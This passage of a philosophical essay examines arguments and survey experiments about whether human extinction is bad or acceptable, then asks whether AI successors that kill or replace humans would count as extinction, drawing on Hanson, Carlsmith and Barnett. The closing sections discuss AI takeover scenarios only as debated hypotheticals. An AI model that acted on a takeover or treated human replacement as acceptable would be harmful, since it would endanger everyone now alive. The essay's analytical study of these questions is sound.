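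Alan Weisman's 2007 bestseller *The World Without Us* brought a similar picture to a much larger audience. Weisman asks readers to suppose that everyone vanishes at once, then describes what would happen to what they left behind. Water fills the New York subway within days because nobody is running the pumps. Houses fall down and forests spread over the suburbs. He expects some of the damage to last, since plastics would persist and unattended nuclear reactors would release radiation. At the end of the book, he proposes limiting each woman to one child, but he doesn't recommend extinction.

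In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May argued that extinction would be a tragedy and might also make the world better. He compared humanity to a tragic character such as King Lear, who does wrong but still has our sympathy when he falls. May wasn't asking anyone alive to die. He distinguished ending people's lives, which would cause great suffering, from not creating new people.

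### The environmental case for human absence

May develops the argument in a later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, which the philosopher Ian James Kidd reviews in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*. Humans destroy habitats, drive other species to extinction and keep animals in terrible conditions. Farmers cut off chickens' beaks and castrate animals without anaesthetic. May argues that to find out what more human lives would add to the world, we have to subtract the suffering people cause from the happiness they enjoy. He also thinks the suffering we inflict on animals has grown over time, so we cannot assume that moral progress will solve the problem.

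One reply is that humans also bring good things into the world. May accepts this and thinks the world would be poorer without anyone who could appreciate beauty, discover truths or reflect on how to live. Kidd finds this plausible but points out that the value of such experiences is hard to define, unlike the horrific harm in a factory farm.

Another reply is that a smaller population would do less damage, so it need not fall to zero. May has some sympathy for this, but a reduced population could grow again and repeat the harm. A third reply is that rich industrial societies do most of the damage, so blaming the whole species would be unfair. May answers that other countries are heading in the same direction. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a prediction about how countries will develop is not a fact about human nature, and rich countries could change too.

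Kidd also raises the possibility that people should stay to repair some of the damage they have done. He admits that humans have so far been more inclined to cause damage than to repair it, but extinction would end the repairs as well as the harm.

Kidd also draws on the philosopher David Cooper, who thinks we can condemn humanity's treatment of animals without weighing human happiness against animal suffering. That seems right about cruelty, which is wrong even if it makes people happy. But if factory farming is wrong, the obvious conclusion is that people should stop doing it. To conclude that there should be no people, we would also have to believe that they won't stop and that what they destroy outweighs everything good about them. May concludes only that the world might be better off without humans if they can't learn to live more decently.

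The environmental case is coherent, since it compares a world with humans to a world without them and counts the animals in both. But it doesn't support the claim that extinction soon would be only a small departure from the normal course of things. If humans do more harm than good every year, as May's pessimistic premises imply, their disappearance in 100 years rather than a million would be an enormous improvement.

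### The logic of impermanence

The critic Adam Kirsch comes closer to the four-step reasoning in a 2023 book about writers who welcome the end of humanity. Some welcome it for the sake of nature, and others because they hope machines or enhanced beings will replace us. He identifies a "logic of impermanence", according to which humans will someday go extinct and we should face that fact. He considers it hard to refute because so many scientific and religious beliefs already treat humanity in its present form as temporary.

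In *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, his review of the book in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin replies that every individual is mortal too, and nobody thinks this alone justifies suicide or murder. His objection works against anyone who treats impermanence as a reason to bring about extinction. Someone who only feels calm about extinction could answer that she isn't recommending anything. But if her calm leads her to ignore a preventable danger, she makes the same mistake as someone who would leave the pneumonia patient untreated.

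Rubin also considers whether mortality could give meaning to the life of a species, as some people think it does for a person. He doubts it, because much of the meaning people find in their short lives comes from linking earlier and later generations, and the last generation would have no later one to link to.

Kirsch doesn't seem entirely convinced by the logic of impermanence either. He writes that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd, and he ends his book hoping that we were not born into the last generation. Both remarks make sense only if it matters when humanity ends.

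### What Weisman's readers don't see

In Weisman's *The World Without Us*, people vanish without dying, so readers see the world after extinction but not the extinction itself. This premise is coherent and reasonable for a book about what nature would do without us. But it would be a mistake to treat readers' feelings about that world as their judgment of an actual extinction.

Judging an actual extinction requires knowing how it happened. May considers several causes and rules out nuclear war because it would harm too many animals. A pandemic that killed only humans might leave nature intact, but more than eight billion people would die. Scheffler's infertility scenario avoids the early deaths, but Kidd notes that the last people are miserable and desperate in *Children of Men*, the film of the novel Scheffler took the scenario from. If AI caused the extinction and kept using the land, there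 might not be any quiet forests left.

So the picture is coherent, but it leaves out the deaths. A reader who takes them into account can still prefer a world without humans, but she would then be accepting the deaths for the sake of that world.

### An observer who would not be there

People who imagine a world without humans usually include an observer. Moynihan says on the FUTURES Podcast that Romantic poets who wrote about ruins imagined a later visitor who would understand what had been lost. Films about the end of the world tend to follow a last survivor, and he can think of hardly any where everyone disappears and the world continues. Philosophers also invent observers. May imagines a congress of animals that puts humanity on trial, and Toby Svoboda imagines visiting extraterrestrial scientists.

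It seems we can imagine a world with no observers, though someone might object that to imagine it is already to observe it. A woman at work can picture her empty kitchen without supposing that she is in it, and palaeontologists describe Jurassic forests that no human saw. Rubin raises a related worry, suggesting that a future without us may be no future at all, since "future" is a human concept. But Earth had a past for billions of years before anyone had the concept of one, so it can presumably have a future without anyone to conceive of it.

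His stronger point is that environmentalists who worked towards a world without humans would be working towards one in which nobody could appreciate what they had achieved. A reader who imagines deer grazing in an overgrown Times Square may find the scene beautiful. Her pleasure is part of what makes the picture attractive, but nobody would feel it in the world she is picturing, so she should leave it out when she judges that world. She can still count the lives of the deer, and she can count the forest if she believes that nature has value apart from anyone's experience.

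Imagined judges have a different problem, because their verdict depends on who sits on the court. Pigs in factory farms would have good reason to vote against us, but pet dogs might not. May's congress is a useful corrective for people who consider only human interests, but a court that ignored those interests would be biased the other way.

### From natural to acceptable

A world without humans can also seem acceptable because extinction is natural. Nearly every species that has ever lived has died out, and people didn't cause most of those extinctions. Psychologists have measured how strongly people prefer natural things to artificial ones, but this preference isn't evidence of whether natural events are good.

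Smallpox was natural, but it killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and hardly anyone regrets that vaccination ended it. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, few people would argue against deflecting it on the grounds that impacts are a natural part of Earth's history. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Deflection might also protect other species, which is why Rubin sees the next major impact as a reason to doubt that Earth would be better off without us.

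An asteroid is worth stopping even if nobody would be to blame for the impact. Someone could call natural disasters acceptable in the sense that they are nobody's fault, but that is only a reason not to punish anyone. Rescuers likewise start digging when a landslide buries a village, without first asking whether somebody caused it.

A better example for the defender is death in old age, which many people find easier to accept than other deaths. But a tumour that kills a child is just as natural, and few people find that easy to accept. On Handfield's account of death, what matters is the good life that a person loses, and a ninety-year-old probably loses little. To apply this to humanity, we would have to know that it is near the end of the good life available to it, and we can't infer that from extinction being natural.

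The argument is even less useful for extinction from AI, which people would have caused. We could call that extinction natural only in the sense that everything people do is part of nature, but then banning a dangerous AI would be as natural as building one. As John Stuart Mill pointed out in his essay *Nature*, calling something natural in this sense gives us no guidance about what to do.

### What the history can and cannot prove

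The belief that humans could disappear permanently is only two or three centuries old, but this doesn't make it false. Most people also learned only recently that Earth goes around the Sun. Fossils and physics support the forecast that humans will be gone one day. The view that extinction would be a tragedy is recent too, and Moynihan finds people stating it clearly only from the 1810s. If being new counted against an idea, it would count against both ideas.

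The history is more useful for showing that people can respond very differently to the same forecast. Russell despaired when he considered the death of the solar system. The Russian writers Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky concluded in the 1890s that humans would have to leave Earth to survive in the long term. Knight expects voluntary human extinction to be good for the planet. These varied responses are a reason to doubt that indifference follows from the forecast.

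The contrast between Shelley and Weisman suggests that framing matters too. Both describe nature continuing without us, but Shelley describes the plague first, and her last man mourns everyone he has lost. A person who feels calm after reading Weisman and horrified after reading Shelley may be thinking about the forest in one case and the deaths in the other, without having changed her mind about anything. But the novelists and philosophers who wrote about extinction don't represent humanity as a whole, so historians can't tell from their work how common either reaction is.

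## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how common different reactions to extinction are by asking many people how bad it would be and changing one detail of the question at a time.

In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, respondents gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). People who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse.

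### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit predicted that most people would think the first 99% of deaths made a greater difference than the last 1%. According to Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a blog post by Schubert, nobody had tested this before. He and his colleagues made three changes to Parfit's outcomes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations, left the kind of catastrophe open, and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants saw these outcomes:

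- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

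The researchers randomly assigned the main sample of 1,251 British people to five versions of the task. One group saw the original outcomes. A second group read about catastrophes that killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. A third group read about catastrophes that sterilized 80% or 100% of people but killed nobody. A fourth group saw the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

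The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave only the original version and the version with a very good future to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The article reports 2,507 participants across the general public and the students, but the figures for the separate studies add up to 2,485.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
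|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right about the general public. Fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants who saw the original outcomes found extinction uniquely bad, while most people working on or concerned about existential risk did.

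These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. With the original outcomes, that was 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans and 34% of the students. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the research, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into such answers, because online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. But a pro-extinctionist might also have deliberately given a different ranking, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many people hold that view.

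### Why the answers changed

More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe affected zebras, or when it sterilized people instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues think this is because most people focus on the victims. When a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, the deaths of the remaining 20% seem to add relatively little. People probably feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human, and sterilization kills nobody, so there is less immediate harm to distract them from the end of the species.

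The evidence for this explanation is uneven. Sterilization doubled the share in Britain, but in the United States the increase from 19% to 29% fell just short of statistical significance. Zebras also differ from humans in more than how much sympathy they attract. Conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species, which may have given participants a reason to care about the last zebra that they didn't have for the last human.

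The reminder's effect suggests that many people also overlook the lost future unless someone draws their attention to it. Participants could have worked out most of its content for themselves, yet it raised the share from 23% to 50% in Britain. Some participants may have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. But about half of those who read it still found the first 80% of deaths worse, so overlooking the future can't be the whole explanation.

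The very good future had the largest effect, which fits the earlier finding that people who expect a better future think extinction would be worse. But Schubert calls it a very strong manipulation. Participants learned that the future would be long and happy, that survivors would certainly recover, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We can't tell how much each contributed. He also suspects that pessimism makes people care less about extinction, because participants in a preliminary study expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. But the 183 Americans in the first survey expected it to be about as good as the present or slightly better, so pessimism may explain less than he thinks.

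### What people mean by choosing the first 80%

It would be easy to conclude that three-quarters of the public hold an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the harm of going extinct. The question can't show that, because the two differences involve very different numbers of deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more. Let x be the additional badness of having no humans at all, measured in deaths. Extinction then counts as uniquely bad only if

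1.6 billion + x > 6.4 billion,

which means that x must be more than 4.8 billion deaths. A person who thinks the loss of humanity's future is as bad as 4 billion deaths holds a further-loss view, and a strong one. She would still choose the first 80%, and the researchers would count her among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers also did not ask whether a world without humans seems natural or normal. Every participant compared the catastrophes with a world in which nothing went wrong. Their answers show how much worse they thought extinction would be than that world, but someone who regards human absence as the normal course of things could have given the same answer as someone who has never considered the idea.

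### Later surveys in the United States and China

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. They surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample.

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
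| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

People who are indifferent to extinction would presumably choose "neither", so these figures suggest that indifference is a minority view but not a rare one. The figures may slightly overstate how common it is. Only 66% of the 2024 participants had called extinction bad, but 74% rated it above the midpoint on a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). At least some of those who had chosen "neither" or "good" must therefore have given it a rating above the midpoint.

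The reasons people gave are also evidence against the public being equivalence theorists. American participants most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering.

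In the 2022 American sample, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk of human extinction at least slightly. The median participant said that the world should spend 11% of its income on doing so, and 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when the 2024 participants ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

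Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction was this century and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median American answers were 5% and 30%, and the median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%. Whether a 30% threshold is too high depends partly on how we measure risk. If we multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, even a 5% risk to 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting later generations.

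The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely a threat to a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. Thinking about the smaller disaster lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over issues such as health care than the other participants did. In another experiment with 568 Americans, some spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Their priorities didn't change either, and they gave lower estimates of the risk than people without the training.

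So people may not base their priorities on how likely and how bad they think extinction is. Coleman and colleagues mention several other possibilities, including that some people believe extinction is inevitable and that reducing the risk for a while would therefore make no difference in the long run. This is essentially the four-step reasoning, but they didn't test how many people accept it.

The Chinese sample is useful because nearly all the other participants in this research live in Britain or the United States. But 143 people from an online panel can't represent China, and the researchers had excluded 59 others for failing an attention check. The similar results are a reason to doubt that only Westerners think extinction would be bad, though they show little about the rest of the world.

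### Adding people to an empty world

Most of these studies start with a populated world, but one experiment in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) also included an empty one. Some of the 369 American participants imagined a world with nobody in it, and others imagined one with 10 billion people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. Participants then rated whether adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person made the world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good.

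| | Added to an empty world | Added to a world of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy person | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy person | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Participants thought the happy newcomer improved the empty world even more than the full one. If they had thought a world without humans was best left alone, they would have rated her at 4 or below. They also thought that adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad, which conflicts with Narveson's idea that we should be neutral about making happy people.

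This is good evidence that people don't favour an empty world just because a question begins with one. It is weaker evidence about extinction. A single person in permanent bliss on an otherwise empty planet is a strange case, and approving of her arrival is different from regretting humanity's disappearance. The Unjournal commissions public reviews of research. In its *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

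Another experiment suggests that people's preference for a larger happy population weakens as the populations being compared grow. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years, with plenty of resources and no overpopulation. In each pair, one civilization was ten times as large as the other. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one, the average rating for happy civilizations was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people. It fell to 4.33 for 1 million and 10 million, and to 3.71 for 1 billion and 10 billion, so on average participants slightly preferred the smaller civilization in the last pair. If they think about extinction in the same way, they may not consider it much worse when told that it would prevent a trillion happy lives rather than a billion. However, some participants mentioned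 crowding in their comments, even though they had been told that there was no overpopulation.

The researchers also asked participants for the ideal size of each civilization. For an unhappy one, the median answer was 100 people. This is puzzling because a population of zero would have avoided all the suffering. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to continue for its own sake, much as Frick does. Some may also have assumed a civilization needs at least a few people to count as one.

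People set a fairly high standard for a populated world. When the researchers described happiness like falling in love and misery like torture, participants said on average that about 75% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Because torture may be more intense than love, another experiment stipulated that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally strong. The average requirement fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Someone who requires 75% could consider a future with 60% happy people worse than an empty one, even if she has no general preference for empty worlds.

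### Preferring harm from natural causes

If people judge natural harms more leniently than human-caused ones, they might accept extinction more readily when they see it as natural. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, report four experiments in which people judged the same harm more negatively when humans had caused it. One scenario, quoted in Siegrist's (2018) talk slides, described a large oil leak that killed more than 1,200 birds. Some participants read that the oil came from an oil platform, others that it had seeped through cracks in the seabed. Participants judged the leak from the platform more negatively, although the same number of birds died in both versions.

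*Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* applied the idea to a wider range of misfortunes. Participants considered pairs of equally severe scenarios, one mostly natural and the other mostly artificial, and tended to prefer the natural one.

One objection is that people may not believe the two harms are equal. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* describes research in which most Americans preferred natural products to artificial ones even when the researchers said the two were chemically identical. But later work found that most Americans don't believe such statements. Similarly, someone who reads about a spill from an oil platform might suspect that it will do further damage, or that the company will let it happen again. Her answer could then reflect a reasonable guess about consequences rather than a preference for nature.

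None of these experiments involved extinction. If the results carry over, we should expect people to find extinction by asteroid somewhat less terrible than extinction by an AI that people built, unless someone first persuaded them to see AI as a natural stage of evolution. The participants also compared one harm with another, so they could prefer the natural seep and still wish that the birds had lived. Their preference therefore gives little support to the idea that natural extinction is acceptable.

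### Large numbers and a different way of thinking

People often fail to adjust their judgments to the size of a problem. Caviola and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Proportions can also distract people from absolute numbers. In another study they describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, even though this saved five fewer lives.

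Insensitivity to numbers could make an early extinction seem minor in two ways. People might feel much the same about 8 billion deaths as about 8 million, and much the same about losing a million years of human life as about losing a thousand. Comparing cases side by side can help with the first problem, as when Coleman and colleagues asked people about a city before asking about the whole world. But the comparison changed only the threshold people stated, not their priorities.

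Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who works on risks from AI, suggests that very large catastrophes put people into a separate, more detached mode of thinking, in which they stop applying the moral judgments they would make about an ordinary death. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), he observes that people who would never consider hurting a child hear about a threat to the species and reply that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive".

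Yudkowsky offers this as an observation about conversations, without experimental support. Anyone who often discusses extinction has probably met such people, but we tend to remember startling remarks better than ordinary ones. Approval of extinction seems uncommon in the surveys, where only 7% to 9% of participants in each sample called it good. The results are still compatible with a weaker version of his idea, because people who rate extinction as very bad on a questionnaire and then rank it below law and order may not feel about it as they would about a death in the family. To test Yudkowsky's suggestion, a psychologist could ask some participants to picture particular children who would die and others to consider only "the species", then compare how many in each group said that humanity deserved to survive.

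### Favouring the existing state

Economists and psychologists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. In a study published in 1991, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of reliability and price. Some of the customers had reliable power and others had frequent cuts. About 60% of those with reliable power ranked their existing service first, as did about 58% of those with frequent cuts. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's service.

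How long something has existed can also affect how people judge it. Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall reported in *Longer Is Better* (2010) that people rated acupuncture more favourably when they read that it was an older practice. Earth had no humans for more than 4.5 billion years, so someone who thinks about the planet's whole history might come to favour human absence for a similar reason. But humans exist now, and most people take the existing state to be a world with people in it, so status quo bias would make extinction seem worse to them than it is.

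Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone thinks that increasing a quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad. We ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present amount is at or near the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. She may have a good explanation, such as the disruption or danger of making any change. If not, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present amount simply because it is the present amount.

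We can apply the test to the date of extinction. Suppose that birth rates are falling and Ada expects humanity to end painlessly in 100 years. She could postpone the end by a million years for $100, but she declines, saying that humans will be gone eventually and the date hardly matters. Now suppose she had expected those extra million years all along, and somebody offered her $100 to bring the end forward to 100 years from now. If the date hardly matters, she should take the money. If she refuses, the extra million years seem to be worth more than $100 to her when she already expects them and less than $100 when she doesn't.

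Ada could answer that accepting the money would make her responsible for ending humanity, whereas declining to pay would only let it end. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, so this is a serious answer. But to give it, she would have to admit that an early end would be a harm, which she denied when she said the date hardly matters.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test, the double reversal test, for people who resist any change. Suppose Ada opposes a fertility treatment that would postpone human extinction, because she thinks 100 years is long enough. A pollutant then threatens to bring extinction forward to 50 years from now, and people adopt the treatment to keep the original date. Later the pollutant breaks down, and the treatment will keep humanity going for a million years unless people abandon it. If Ada believes that 100 years is best, she should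 want them to abandon it. If she would rather keep it, she probably objected at first only because it would have changed the date she was used to.

Some people would pass both tests. Someone who accepts Lenman's argument might take the $100, at least if she set aside her personal reasons for wanting humanity to continue. A committed pro-extinctionist would abandon the treatment. Their views could still be mistaken, but not because of status quo bias.

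The experiments described here did not ask participants Ada's questions, but psychologists easily could. They could tell half of the participants that humanity will end in 100 years and the other half that it will end in a million, then offer each group the other date. If most people in both groups kept their original date, as the electricity customers kept their service, calm acceptance of an early end would seem to come more from habit than from a judgment about what is lost.

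## Whether a future of AI successors counts as a future without humans

Survey respondents who call human extinction bad presumably mean the end of people like themselves. Some philosophers use "human" more broadly. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". MacAskill and Hilary Greaves use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, meaning roughly that their interests matter as much as ours. Those descendants could belong to another species or be machines.

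If humanity is extinct once nothing that counts as human is left, the same events can count as extinction under some of these definitions but not others. The table assumes that a being without feelings has no moral status, and that an AI built by humans counts as their descendant.

| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills all intelligent life on Earth | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
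| An AI without feelings kills everyone and carries on | Extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |
| An AI with feelings and interests like ours kills everyone and carries on | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct |
| Everyone copies their mind onto a computer, and no biological humans remain | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if the copies have feelings |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing extinction from AI, raises the last case as an open question. It also suggests that people might agree more easily on which scenarios count as extinction than on what would benefit humanity. The table gives some reason to doubt this, at least for scenarios involving AI.

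Suppose Vera and Will both sign a petition against human extinction. By extinction, Vera means the end of the species, while Will uses Greaves and MacAskill's definition. A company then proposes to build conscious machines that will inherit the Earth after people stop having children. Vera objects that she signed the petition to prevent this, but Will might support the plan. They already disagreed about what counts as human extinction when they signed.

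A broad definition can be useful to someone interested in the whole long-term future who wants one word for everyone whose life would contribute to it. But it doesn't make killing people less bad. In the third row of the table, more than eight billion people die. Torres has observed that under the broad definitions this would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone, because some of "humanity" would survive. Calling a machine human also doesn't give it feelings. Whichever definition we use, we still have to ask what would be lost and what would replace it.

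The choice of definition also affects how strong the case is that humans will eventually be gone. The natural record supports that premise for *Homo sapiens*, which could end just by evolving into another species. It provides much less evidence about Earth-originating intelligent life, which might last for billions of years in one form or another. Someone who accepts the broad definition therefore has less reason to regard a future without humans as the normal course of things.

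### Whether our own descendants would be just as strange

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs will be "literally our descendants". In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person shapes her behaviour and that of her descendants. He argues that most of this has been culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. He says developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build. He compares people who want to hold AI back to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber the people at home.

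Hanson also argues that the future would be alien to us even without AI. Anthropologists have found that human culture can vary enormously. Cultures have changed a great deal over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to become more than fifty times faster within about a century. Our descendants would then soon have very different values and more power than we have, perhaps within some of our lifetimes. He sees fear of AI as largely a fear of this future. People displaced by their own descendants might at least live off their investments, though he says even this is far from certain.

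The argument from descent is the weaker of the two. Hanson points out that natural selection promotes instincts to favour our descendants, but people who use contraception are not making a mistake just because natural selection works against it. His comparison with space settlement also leaves out the danger. If there were a 10% chance that the first settlers would come back and kill everyone, people on Earth would have good reason to be careful about whom they sent. Hanson considers a murderous AI very unlikely, partly because developers monitor and test their systems. That is a prediction about how AIs will behave, and calling them descendants does not support it.

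The argument about changing values is better because it questions the comparison baseline. Suppose a future run on present human values would be worth 100, but human values will drift, so the future we would get without AI is worth 30, and an AI future would be worth 20. Comparing the AI future with the first figure gives a loss of 80, when the real loss is 10. So if Hanson is right about drift, many people exaggerate how much of the long-term future's value AI could take away. These figures leave out the people an AI takeover might kill. They also show a loss of 70 from drift itself, which Hanson's argument gives us no reason to ignore.

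### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's criticism in three steps.

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for their own group.

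Carlsmith thinks the dispute is mainly about the second step. Some differences are worth fearing. If Bob likes murder and is about to become powerful, his neighbours aren't bigots for wanting to restrain him. He also notes that people who are very worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs and don't object to minds made of silicon.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill roles in a human economy, and because laws will constrain them as they constrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for either point. A system can learn to do a job without acquiring the values of the person who used to do it. And laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power.

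Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the argument about drift, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how much ancient people would object to our values if they thought about them carefully. If human values really would drift until our descendants created a world that was worthless by our standards, Carlsmith says that anyone who cares about the future would have "a need to exert more control". Human drift would then be a second problem, and it would give us no reason to worry less about AI successors.

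Controlling our descendants' values sounds sinister, and Hanson asks, aren't we glad the ancient Greeks didn't do it to us? Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. He thinks a better first test is whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they left our values alone. Perhaps Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

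Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. On his account, the Greeks would be horrified by us even if they understood us completely. If so, it is hard to see why we should follow their example.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to the problem. He distinguishes such control from brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that will create Bill instead hasn't altered Sally's mind, since she never exists. This reasoning would not excuse altering the mind of an AI that already existed.

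One reader of Carlsmith's essay noted that Hanson also thinks AIs wouldn't necessarily unite against us. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. Another reader replied that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably on our side. Rivalry between AIs would make some takeover stories less likely, but people could still die in a conflict that had little to do with them.

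### Whether AI would destroy the long-term future

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, addresses utilitarians who want to delay it. By his account, they usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. He accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But an AI that killed everyone could then build a civilization across many galaxies, and a supporter of the total view has no reason in principle to care whether the members of that civilization are human.

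Barnett says that if such a takeover killed everyone now alive, it would be a moral disaster. But he claims that the loss would be more like one generation replacing another than like an asteroid impact, and that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He allows that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, for example by showing that AIs would probably not be conscious.

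He then estimates how many people alive today would die because of a delay. Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and that AI could otherwise have prevented the deaths during those years. At about 68 million deaths a year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. It would save 1% of the population in expectation, so it would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved.

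That calculation is very favourable to AI, since it assumes that new treatments would save everyone from the first day of the pause. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one critic agreed that a pause isn't worthwhile on utilitarian grounds if each year reduces the risk by less than about one percentage point and future lives count for nothing. But the critic expects a larger reduction and thinks future lives count for something.

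If AI successors do count, the case for delay can hold even if an AI future would be almost as valuable as a human one. Suppose a trillion people would live later if humans stayed in control, and that an AI future would be worth just 1% less than theirs. The difference would be equivalent to 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive now. Barnett could answer that the AI future might equally well be 1% better, and the same arithmetic would then favour building AI sooner. He thinks we know too little to assume either. An impartial utilitarian therefore has to judge replacement by what the successors would be like, and can't assume it is harmless just because something would replace us.

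### What successors would need to be like

One requirement is that AI successors have experiences. Barnett notes that many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, expect AIs to be conscious because they believe consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of. The blogger Scott Alexander is less confident in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He suggests that anything clever enough to outcompete us might have to be conscious, but also that only a few of the useful ways of processing information might involve consciousness. In that case consciousness could disappear from the universe, which he thinks might be a total loss.

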